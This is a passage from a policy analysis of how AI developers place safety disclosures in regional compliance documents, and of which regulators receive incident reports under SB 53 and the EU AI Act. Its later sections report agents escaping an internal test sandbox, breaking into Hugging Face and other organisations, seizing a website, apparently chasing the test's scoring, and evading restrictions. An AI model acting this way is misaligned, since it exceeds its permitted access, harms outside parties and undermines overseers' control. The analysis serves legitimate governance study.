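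Steinfeld's eye-tracking experiment, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch summarise, suggests that most people won't click a link to read a policy. One group of 64 people saw a checkbox with a link to a privacy policy, and almost 80% of them ticked the box without following the link. The other group saw the policy itself, which was only 451 words long, and spent close to a minute looking at it. Most readers of a system card may therefore miss a compliance framework that they can reach only through a link in the card.

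Brackin cites Steinfeld for the finding that people who do open a policy skim it, using headings and first sentences to judge what is relevant. On the role of headings, Brackin also cites *How Users Read and Comprehend Privacy Policies* (Vu, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) and a 2009 eye-tracking study by Buscher and colleagues, in which readers skipped body text under headings that looked irrelevant. This evidence makes it likely that a heading can put readers off, but it doesn't show how strongly the name of another state does so.

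McDonald, Reeder and colleagues came closer to the problem of separate documents in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. In 2008, they gave each of 749 people one of 15 versions of a privacy policy and asked them to find answers in it. Some people had an ordinary policy, some had a *layered notice* (a one-screen summary with a link to the full text), and the rest had a standardised report called Privacy Finder. When asked whether the company could use their phone number for telemarketing, 61% of people with Privacy Finder answered correctly, compared with 39% of those with ordinary policies and 28% of those with layered notices.

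People with layered notices did worse than the 33% they could expect from guessing among the three possible answers. The researchers concluded that few of them had gone on to the full policy, even though the answer to their question wasn't in the summary. These readers still rated the layered notices easier to understand than the other formats.

The wording of a link made a large difference when readers were asked whether a company linked to a web form for leaving its marketing list. One layered notice explained the opt-out on its first page, and 92% of its readers answered correctly. A second company's notice called its link only "our Web form", and 18% answered correctly. A system card link labelled "our compliance framework" is similarly unhelpful to someone who wants to know about manipulation and has no reason to think the answer is there.

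Long general documents could be just as bad. One company's ordinary policy ran to 13 printed pages, with the opt-out link halfway through, in the middle of a paragraph with no heading, and only 33% of its readers answered correctly. Moving a finding from a California document to an unmarked paragraph of a long system card may do very little to help readers find it.

Regional sections that open only on a click may lose readers too. Brackin had to use an automated browser to collect 62% of the policies in the audit, and found that California sections were often closed by default. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked the eyes of 48 people, mostly university students, as they read a 2,000-word social media policy. One group read continuous text, another had closed sections with only the titles showing, and a third had closed sections with a one-sentence summary under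 each title. People skipped sections most often when they saw only titles, and less often when they also saw summaries.

Comprehension didn't differ measurably between the layouts, but with 15 to 17 people per layout, the study could have missed fairly large differences. On average, people answered 63% of the questions correctly. They were most satisfied with the layout that showed only titles. A company that chose a layout by asking people which one they liked best could therefore end up with the one in which they skip the most.

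The paper's figures for viewing time conflict. By the averages, people spent the least time looking at the layout with titles alone, but in the reported significance tests, the layout with summaries had the shortest time. Swapped labels would explain this. The finding about skipping may still be sound because it comes from separate charts of reading order. The section titles named topics rather than places, so the study can't show what a regional label does, but it suggests that a one-sentence summary under the heading might keep some readers from skipping the section.

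### How many people a regional heading affects

Brackin estimates that about 13% of users miss a disclosure because it is in a regional section. He starts with the 26% of people who opened the policy in the first NameDrop study and guesses that half of them skip the regional section. On the same assumptions, 87% of users miss the disclosure in total, because 74% never open the policy. Moving the text out of the regional section would help only the 13%.

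The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension online contractual terms* gives estimates from less than 1% to roughly 20% for the share of people who open terms and privacy policies. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked more than 48,000 people's visits to software companies' websites in 2007, and fewer than 0.2% of those people opened the terms. This is the largest study that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite.

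| Share who open the document | If 10% of them skip the regional section | If 50% skip it | If 90% skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (NameDrop, students) | 2.6% | 13% | 23.4% |
| 20% (top of the Behavioural Insights Team range) | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% (near the bottom of that range) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% (software terms, 2007) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.18% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because they assume that everyone who opens the policy would see the disclosure if it were in the general text. People who leave after 14 seconds wouldn't. If one in ten would see it, Brackin's 13% becomes 26% × 10% × 50% = 1.3%. For ordinary consumers, an effect of about 1% or less seems more plausible than 13%. For a service with 100 million users, 1% is still a million people.

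Brackin gives another figure that is easy to misread. In answer to the objection that longer policies would overload readers, Brackin argues that moving disclosures into the general text would raise the probability that users encounter them "from roughly 37% to near-certainty". The paper doesn't derive the 37%, but it matches the share of companies in which the audit found no siloed disclosure (46 of 123), which isn't the probability that a user reads a disclosure. Brackin also assumes that only 26% of users open the policy at all, so that probability can't be as high as 37%. On Brackin's assumptions, the move would raise it from 13% to 26%.

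### Who reads AI documentation

These estimates don't apply directly to system cards and compliance frameworks, which have different readers. Developers don't seem to publish figures on who opens these documents, so the best available way to judge who will find a regional section is to consider what each kind of reader wants and how much time they have.

Someone signing up for a chatbot is in much the same position as the students joining NameDrop. She wants to use the product and probably won't open a system card, whatever its sections are called. If she learns about a dangerous capability, it will be from the news or someone she knows.

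A manager choosing a model for an Ohio hospital is more likely to open the system card, and may spend an hour on it. But she may never have heard of SB 53, and a document written for a California law looks like something for the developer's lawyers. She is in the middle range of the foraging example, where readers use the heading to decide whether to read on. Regional labels therefore probably affect business customers most, and those customers' decisions also affect patients and employees who never see the documents.

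A regional label can attract researchers and policy analysts. A compliance framework contains commitments that a state can enforce, so an analyst comparing developers might open it before the voluntary policy. She would take "SB 53" in a title as a sign that the document is worth reading, while the hospital manager would take it as a reason to skip it. A technology reporter in California would know the law, but one in London on a deadline could reasonably take the document for a local story and rely on the system card's executive summary.

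AI assistants now do some of this reading for people. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) separates choosing a source, such as one page among hundreds of search results, from looking for the answer inside it, and describes both as tedious when someone needs a very specific fact from many large documents. An assistant can do both, and it won't skip a section because the heading is dull. The hospital manager could ask whether a developer tests for manipulation and get an answer from a framework she would never have opened.

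Assistants can also have this problem. An assistant may stop searching when it finds a plausible passage in a system card and never look for the compliance framework. If it finds the right text under a California heading, it may tell a user in Ohio that the finding applies to Californians. It may also miss text in a long document, as Xie and colleagues' model did with whole privacy policies. A developer could check for these problems in an afternoon by asking several assistants questions as a user in Ohio and noting which documents they cite.

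### Whether a few expert readers are enough

The best defence of regional documents is that the public doesn't need to read them. One competent person can read a compliance framework and write an article that reaches far more people than the framework would. She can leave out the legal terms, explain that a finding in the framework applies everywhere, and compare it with what other companies say. The developer knows such people exist, so it has a reason to be careful about what it publishes under any heading. On this view, moving a sentence from one public document to another doesn't help ordinary users, because they don't read either one.

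The evidence on reading habits supports much of this argument. If 98% of people miss a clause about their first-born child, most of what the public knows about any long document must come from the few who read it. For example, anyone can now learn from Brackin's audit, without opening Thomson Reuters' policy, that the policy's California section has tables of data sales.

But experts can be slow. Brackin published the audit six years after the CCPA took effect, and it covered only large companies, so customers of smaller ones still don't have one. Frontier AI has far fewer developers and attracts much more attention, so experts should be faster and more thorough there.

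Two and a half weeks after Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a close observer of AI companies' safety policies posted about it on an online forum and admitted to not having read it. The observer hadn't expected a new framework, knew little about state law, and guessed that California's rules might explain why the framework was separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. If someone who follows these policies closely hadn't read the document by then, a hospital manager almost certainly hadn't either.

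The delay may have an innocent explanation, since it probably included the end-of-year holidays. The observer did some of an expert's job by telling people in many countries that the framework existed, but described its contents by copying Anthropic's own announcement in full. Companies are unlikely to point out in an announcement what a framework leaves out or where it differs from the voluntary policy, so the public needs an independent reader to do that.

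The observer also complained that the framework, which Anthropic had put on a separate "trust portal", was hard to download or copy from. The pages looked like a series of images. The observer asked Claude to fetch the file, and Claude did so by monitoring the page's network traffic until it found the address of an ordinary PDF. The post included a link, so later readers could skip this step.

A barrier like this does little to stop someone who wants to read the text once from beginning to end, but it makes it harder for experts to quote passages accurately, search for a term across several companies' documents or compare versions. A copy saved in December 2025, for example, would show whether Anthropic's framework covered manipulation from the start. Many AI assistants would also have trouble with a page of images, as would blind people's screen readers. Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons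 for using the portal, since companies often keep security documents for customers in portals, but a plain web page or PDF would have served outside readers better.

This episode suggests that a developer shouldn't count on expert readers in the first weeks after a release, when many customers are deciding whether to adopt a model, though one case can't show how reliable they are in general. Experts also choose what to write about, so a finding on biological weapons will probably get an article somewhere, but a change in how often a developer reassesses its models might not.

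### Pages that change with the visitor's location

An expert in California and a customer in Ohio may see different versions of the same web page. About 26% of the websites that Smeets and colleagues examined changed with the visitor's location, either by blocking some visitors or by showing a cookie notice or a "Do Not Sell" link only in certain places. The share was 45% among US sites and 11% among EU sites. News sites varied by location far more often than government sites. The researchers think companies adapt their sites for commercial reasons, offering fewer privacy options where the law is less strict.

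The study covered notices and links, not the text of policies, which Hosseini and colleagues found to be mostly the same for everyone. It included no AI documentation, and there is no evidence that any developer shows different system cards to different visitors. But most large AI developers are American companies with customers worldwide, and international commercial sites adapt to location most often. A website's footer could easily show a link to a compliance framework only to visitors in California.

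A link shown only to visitors from some regions is harder to detect than a section with an off-putting heading. A researcher in San Francisco who sees the link has no reason to suspect that others don't, and a reader in Ohio who doesn't see it has no reason to suspect that it exists. Anyone checking a developer's documents should therefore load, from several regions, both the documents and the pages that link to them.

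### Measuring the effect

A fairly simple experiment could replace Brackin's guess of 50% with a measurement. Researchers would recruit people who live outside California and the EU and give them a shortened system card of about 2,000 words. One passage would state that the model had helped novices with a step in making a biological weapon. Half the participants, chosen at random, would see the passage under the heading "Biological risk", and the rest would see it in the same place under "California disclosures: biological risk". Both headings should name the subject, because otherwise a difference might only show that people prefer headings that tell them what a section is about.

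Participants would need a reason to read, such as deciding whether a clinic should use the model. After a short unrelated task, with the document closed, they would answer a question about what the testers had found. Recall is a better main outcome than eye movements, because Xiao and colleagues found that people could skip more without measurably understanding less. Participants should also answer a second question about whether the finding applies to the model as sold in their own state, because someone could remember the passage perfectly and still believe it concerned only Californians.

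The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 60% would remember the finding under the neutral heading and 45% under the regional one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

That makes 340 people in all, fewer than in either NameDrop study. If Brackin's guess is right and half of readers skip the section, recall would fall from 60% to about 30%, and 40 people per group would be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop of only five points would take about 1,530 per group. A study with 170 per group that found no difference would rule out an effect as large as the one Brackin assumes, but not a small one. Brackin accepts that such a result would undermine the paper's main concern, even if companies do organise their policies this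 way.

Adding Californians to the experiment would show why the heading matters. If Californians remembered the finding equally well under both headings and people in Ohio didn't, the cause would be the name of the place rather than a general dislike of legal-sounding titles. Comparing the two effects would take about 340 people in each of four groups. A smaller addition would be a third version for the Ohio readers, with a one-sentence summary of the finding after the California heading, to test whether the summary improves recall.

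People in an experiment read more than they would at home, so the results would apply to people who have already opened a document and wouldn't show how many open one. Developers are better placed to measure that. A company could randomly show each visitor to its website a link labelled either "California compliance framework" or "How we manage severe risks", and count how many people from each region click on each version.

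## Judging whether regulators elsewhere receive the information

Ohio's attorney general can read OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as easily as California's can, because OpenAI publishes it. A *regulator-only filing* reaches a second authority only if the law lets the first one share it and officials there decide to. A reviewer can therefore check a developer's published documents quickly and spend most of the time on the filings.

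Publication also gives outside authorities promises to enforce. Many already have laws against misleading consumers, and a promise on a company's website is a public statement, whichever law prompted it. An attorney general in a state without an AI law could probably compare a company's California compliance framework with its conduct and sue if the two differ.

### What US states may pass on

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, allows but does not require the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list doesn't mention foreign governments or other states. "Appropriate state agencies" almost certainly means California's own, because the phrase appears next to "the Legislature" and "the Governor". Before sharing a report, officials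 must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

The same rule covers whistleblowers' reports but not the regular summaries of risk from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Federal officials might therefore learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning that the developer's assessment had predicted the deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call such restrictions confusing because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, where the federal government usually leads.

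An official in Ohio can't obtain either kind of filing through a public-records request, because both are exempt. The Legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle.

Illinois copied most of these rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the one the governor signed, lets the state emergency agency and the attorney general send incident reports to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies". The capital S makes it clearer that these are Illinois agencies. The bill again leaves internal-use summaries off the list of documents that can be shared, and it exempts the reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act. A drafter should check these points against the enacted version, Public Act 104-0538.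 Anyone relying on New York's Department of Financial Services to share incident reports should check the statute and the department's rules.

Employees can also inform federal authorities. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The provision doesn't name regulators in other states or countries, so an employee who wants to write to the AI Office in Brussels would need advice on whether another law protects her.

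California itself could stop receiving reports, because its Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state.

### What the European AI Office may pass on

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential what they learn in applying the Act. Under its fifth paragraph, however, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. They must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the regulator's country that guarantees adequate protection.

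The word "regulatory" may exclude some of the bodies best able to use the information. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and does research but isn't a regulator. The paragraph also leaves unclear whether a US state agency would qualify. A country that hasn't appointed an AI regulator may have nobody to receive the information.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena urged the United States to use this provision. They treated the exchange as something governments still had to set up, with some upfront cost, and called failing to do so a missed opportunity.

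Even with an arrangement in place, an outside authority would depend on the AI Office to notice what mattered and send it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An official who must assess a long Model Report, chase missing details and handle a new incident may not have time to brief a ministry on another continent.

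### Testing agreements between companies and governments

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with its British counterpart. An authority with such access can run its own tests, for example for harmful manipulation, instead of relying on a summary of the developer's tests.

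The agreements are voluntary, so a government that annoys a company could lose access. They also provide different information from incident reports. A tester can find out what a model can do, but won't learn that it escaped from a test inside the company last month unless someone there mentions it.

Ten governments, including Kenya's, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to cooperate on research, testing and guidance. Members can learn from each other how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, but membership gives them no right to see what a developer has filed with another member.

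### Who was owed a report on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

| Authority | Was a report due? | Deadline | What it is known to have received |
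|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Arguably not | 15 days from discovery, so August 5 at the latest | Any filing is confidential |
| European AI Office | Disputed | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the Code | Notice of the incident from OpenAI |
| New York and Illinois recipients | No, the duties start on January 1, 2027 | None | No filing required |
| Attorneys general of 15 other states | No duty under the frontier AI laws | None | Public accounts, on which they based a letter to OpenAI |
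| A country with no frontier AI law | No | None | Public accounts |

SB 53 was in force, so California had the best claim of any US state to receive the information. But three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. Financial losses were far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their own developer, could still apply.

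Arnold and Llerena consider each of its conditions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't clear in July whether they had tried to hide this or had just used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests designed to produce deception probably doesn't apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, since a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury. They conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report.

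KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute doesn't support this. Its exception covers only incidents of deception, and only in tests designed to elicit deception. If the agents had injured someone, the exception would not have applied, even though the incident began in a test.

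Officials might not have learned much from a California report anyway. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 probably contained more than that. The state could have learned further details from OpenAI's next summary of internal-use risks, if the company had assessed this risk, but outsiders can't check.

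The California Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report might hint at whether OpenAI filed. It is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even without names, readers would easily recognise an entry about agents breaking into another AI company. If OpenAI didn't file, the report could omit the best-known AI incident of the year.

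Illinois's law came a few months too late to apply to the incident, although the governor signed it on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An identical break-in next year would raise the same doubts there and in New York, because all three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. Congress could change this with the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes a 72-hour deadline and four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm.

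### What Brussels received

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under European law, though similar ones in future may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The main counterargument is that the duty to report applies only once a company has placed a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was internal and never released. On that reading, Europe would have the least right to know about the most capable models.

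If the break-in was a cybersecurity breach in the Code's sense and OpenAI discovered its role on July 21, the five-day limit for giving notice ran out on July 26, a week before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official on July 31 as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. That would put OpenAI's notice before July 21, but a better source needs to confirm the timing.

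A company can tell the AI Office about an incident without filing a formal report. OpenAI did file one about another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German website and exchanged messages there. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. In a third case, RubyGems, the Commission told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. A regulator elsewhere that asked the Commission for "the incident reports" might therefore miss incidents that the AI Office knew about through informal contact.

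Outside researchers, not OpenAI or any regulator, found the German website takeover. A confidential filing can't include an incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

The AI Office later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One concerned the Hugging Face break-in, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. But the Commission can fine a company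 for supplying incomplete information, which gives the AI Office more leverage than an authority that can only request information.

### What other authorities did

US authorities that received no filing used older laws. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. According to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026), it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices doesn't depend on how much computation a model used or whether anyone died, so it can ask about incidents that fall outside SB 53.

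On November 16, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company had answered the attorney general's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted correspondence. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the office. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the lawsuit has made the figure of 80 public, so regulators in Ohio or anywhere else can now ask OpenAI about it.

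Fifteen other states began with a letter to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, which include Texas and Florida but not California, New York, Illinois or Ohio. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. Preserved records may help in a later investigation, but the letter didn't oblige OpenAI to hand anything over.

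The Pennsylvania announcement also suggests that officials can make mistakes when they work from public accounts. It says OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model", but the agents had escaped from an internal test. The difference matters to a regulator because a recall or a sales ban would not address a model that was never on sale.

Public accounts improved over the summer. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed many open questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice. According to early reports, the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. By late August, regulators anywhere could read that correction for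 free. It was probably more useful to them than the short statement SB 53 would have required.

An outside authority can't count on this happening again, because METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which discourages disclosure. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments, and that other developers' silence didn't prove they had no such incidents.

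### A country with no frontier AI law

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since joined them. Suppose Kenya still has no such law and a bank in Nairobi runs its customer service on an OpenAI model. Developers, including OpenAI, would not have to tell Kenya's government when their agents break out of a test.

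Kenyan officials could read everything OpenAI and METR published about the July incident on the same day as officials in Brussels. They couldn't obtain the California filing, because Kenya isn't on the state's list and the records exemption blocks requests for it. The AI Office could share its information only if Kenya had a confidentiality arrangement with the EU and a regulatory authority to receive it. If the break-in had exposed Kenyans' personal data, data-protection law might have led to a report on the stolen data, but not on how the agents escaped.

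The remaining option is to ask OpenAI. California, OpenAI's home state, has subpoena power over the company but says it still received mostly public material. Kenya would negotiate from a much weaker position, although a large enough bank might get answers by making them a condition of its contract.

### Confidentiality and the authorities left out

The best reason for keeping filings confidential is security. A full account of how agents escaped may describe a software flaw that other companies haven't fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker but valid reason, since details of a test can reveal an unreleased model's abilities.

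Supporters also argue that companies write more frankly when the public won't read the result. That is plausible for a filing to a technical agency, but less convincing in Illinois, where the attorney general will receive every incident report. The attorney general could later oppose the company in court, so the company's lawyers will probably draft the report with that in mind.

None of these reasons justifies withholding the information from another regulator that can keep it confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to separate publication from confidential disclosure to authorities. Publication can let rivals copy a company, but a regulator is legally required to protect the information it receives. The people it serves may also use the same model as the Californians whose officials received the report. If the model's agents can break into a company in one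 country, they can break into a hospital in another, and the hospital's government needs to know about the earlier break-in.

However, each additional recipient could leak the information. A public-records law in Ohio or Kenya might not exempt a document that California's law does. Some governments might also use an unfixed flaw for hacking instead of warning anyone. These risks justify choosing recipients carefully and withholding technical details until the flaw is fixed, but they do little to justify withholding the fact that an incident occurred, which is hard to exploit and is often enough to prompt the right questions.

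The secrecy rules in SB 53 and Article 78 bind only the authorities, so a developer that files a report with California or the EU can also send a copy to any other government. OpenAI told Bloomberg in July that it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the break-in, although no US law clearly required it to at the time.

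## Deciding where each disclosure should go

When a developer finds a substantive disclosure that appears only in a regional document, the quickest fix is to copy it into the system card. A developer that keeps finding such disclosures may do better to rearrange its documents. It has four main options, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal substantive disclosure, with regional sections for procedures | Brackin's proposal for privacy policies | Readers everywhere get the same facts | SB 53 requires a framework that is mostly substance |
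| One public compliance document for several laws | OpenAI | Readers in one region see what other regions' laws require | People who don't know the laws may not open it |
| A compliance framework kept apart from a voluntary policy | Anthropic, and OpenAI too | The company can set ambitious goals without making them legally binding | The two documents can cover different risks |
| A short general summary that links to regional detail | Layered privacy notices | Quick to read | Readers tend to stop at the summary |

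### One document for several laws

A single compliance document is practical because the laws require similar things. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks and reduce them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that California, New York and Illinois were moving the country towards a common baseline.

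The laws differ more on which risks count. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. A developer writing one document should start from the EU's list and add whatever appears only in state law, roughly as OpenAI did. OpenAI also kept its region-specific text short. Its framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the EU, which is useful to regulators but which general readers can skip.

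Requiring fewer documents can leave the public less informed. In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code doesn't guarantee a public summary, so if California had agreed, OpenAI could have published one fewer document for people everywhere to read.

A short summary with links works only if the summary contains the finding. In the privacy-policy experiment by McDonald and colleagues, people with layered notices did worse than chance on a question the first page didn't answer. A summary that says only "We assess manipulation risks (see our EU documentation)" would probably fail in the same way.

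### The four rules

Brackin proposes these rules for privacy policies:

1. The main text states every substantive practice, for all readers.
2. Regional sections contain only procedures, such as how to opt out or where to complain.
3. If a substantive disclosure appears only in a regional section, the policy presumptively breaks the standard.
4. Regional sections may refer back to the main text, for example by repeating that the company sells data before explaining how Californians can opt out.

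A company can overcome the presumption by showing that it follows the practice in only one region. Brackin judges this by much the same three questions that the audit suggests to outsiders.

Brackin's argument for the rules rests partly on how people interpret silence. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires. Someone who reads a whole privacy policy and finds nothing clear about face scans will therefore infer that the company doesn't make them, even if every sentence in the policy is true. The inference is less certain with a system card, because silence about a risk may only mean that the developer didn't test for it. The developer should therefore state its position.

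AI developers can't follow the rule that regional sections contain only procedures. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that covers frameworks, requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. Nearly all of this is substance, so a framework limited to procedures would be unlawful. The rule needs a small change for AI so that a regional document may contain any amount of substance, provided that a general document contains equivalent substance.

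### Objections to universal disclosure

Brackin argues that moving a disclosure into the main text requires no new research or legal review because the information already exists. This is too optimistic even for privacy policies. Moving "We sell your personal information" from a California section to the main text turns a claim about Californians into a claim about everyone, so somebody has to check that it is true of people elsewhere. The check should be easier for AI, because developers usually offer the same model everywhere. Upkeep will take more work than the first move, since a developer that revises a risk tier in its compliance framework must remember to revise the copy. Even so, the total work is small compared with testing the model.

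Brackin argues that regional procedures need regional wording but facts don't. For example, "We collect biometric identifiers including facial geometry" is equally accurate in every state. This argument works less well for the word "sell", which has a wider meaning in California law than in ordinary speech.

AI documents have the same difficulty with conclusions. Whether "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk" is true depends on whether the writer uses SB 53's definition or the much higher bar in Anthropic's voluntary policy, whereas a finding such as "The model helped novices complete a step in growing a virus" is true or false regardless of the statute. A developer can copy its findings into the general document unchanged, but should put the definition beside any conclusion that uses a legal term.

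Brackin argues that if the risk of overloading readers justified leaving things out, it would justify leaving out almost anything. The paper supposes that universal disclosure would make a privacy policy 10–15% longer. The average policy in the audit had about 4,200 words, so this would add 420 to 630 words, or roughly two minutes' reading. Most people in the NameDrop experiments spent less time than that on the entire policy, and the extra text could make other disclosures harder to find.

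An extra page makes a long system card only slightly longer, so Brackin's reply works for AI documents if the developer puts important findings in the executive summary.

**Convenience for residents.** A Californian can now find the categories of data a company sells and the way to opt out in one section. Brackin accepts that universal disclosure would scatter some of this information and suggests cross-references as a remedy. The people who rely on an AI compliance framework are mostly regulators, lawyers and analysts who want to check it against the statute. For them, a developer could add a table listing each legal duty and the page that meets it. The developer could also leave the framework whole and copy its findings elsewhere, so Californians would lose nothing.

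When a practice really does differ by region, Brackin suggests stating the limit in the policy, for instance by specifying that the company sells data only from people who use its services in California. This works well for AI, where a developer's promises may differ by region even if its model doesn't. For example, OpenAI's promise to update its Model Report covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and a general document could state both the promise and its limit in one sentence.

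Brackin also considers whether the information would merely confuse people with no legal remedy, and rejects the idea as paternalistic. This reply is stronger for AI than the paper's argument requires, because a hospital that learns of a weakness in a model can buy a different one, whatever its rights under Ohio law.

### Liability as a reason for separate documents

Unlike these objections, SB 53 explains why a developer would want two safety policies. The law doesn't set the standards or methods in a company's framework, but it requires the company to follow whatever it publishes (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a way to make voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

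The developer therefore chooses how much liability to accept. If it promises in its framework to test every model monthly, it can break the law twelve times a year, whereas a promise to test "regularly" is much harder to break. Detailed promises also create more work at each release, because the transparency report must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. California encourages developers to make their transparency reports better than industry practice, but gives them no extra legal protection for doing so.

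Developers got a practical reason to worry in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first model OpenAI had placed in the "high" cybersecurity category of its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage for any such model, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It called its own wording ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

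OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework three and a half months later and named it, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI didn't mention the dispute in the announcement, and it may have wanted a new document anyway before EU enforcement began in August. But the new framework would be harder to violate. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities, without tying specific safeguards to specific risk tiers. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

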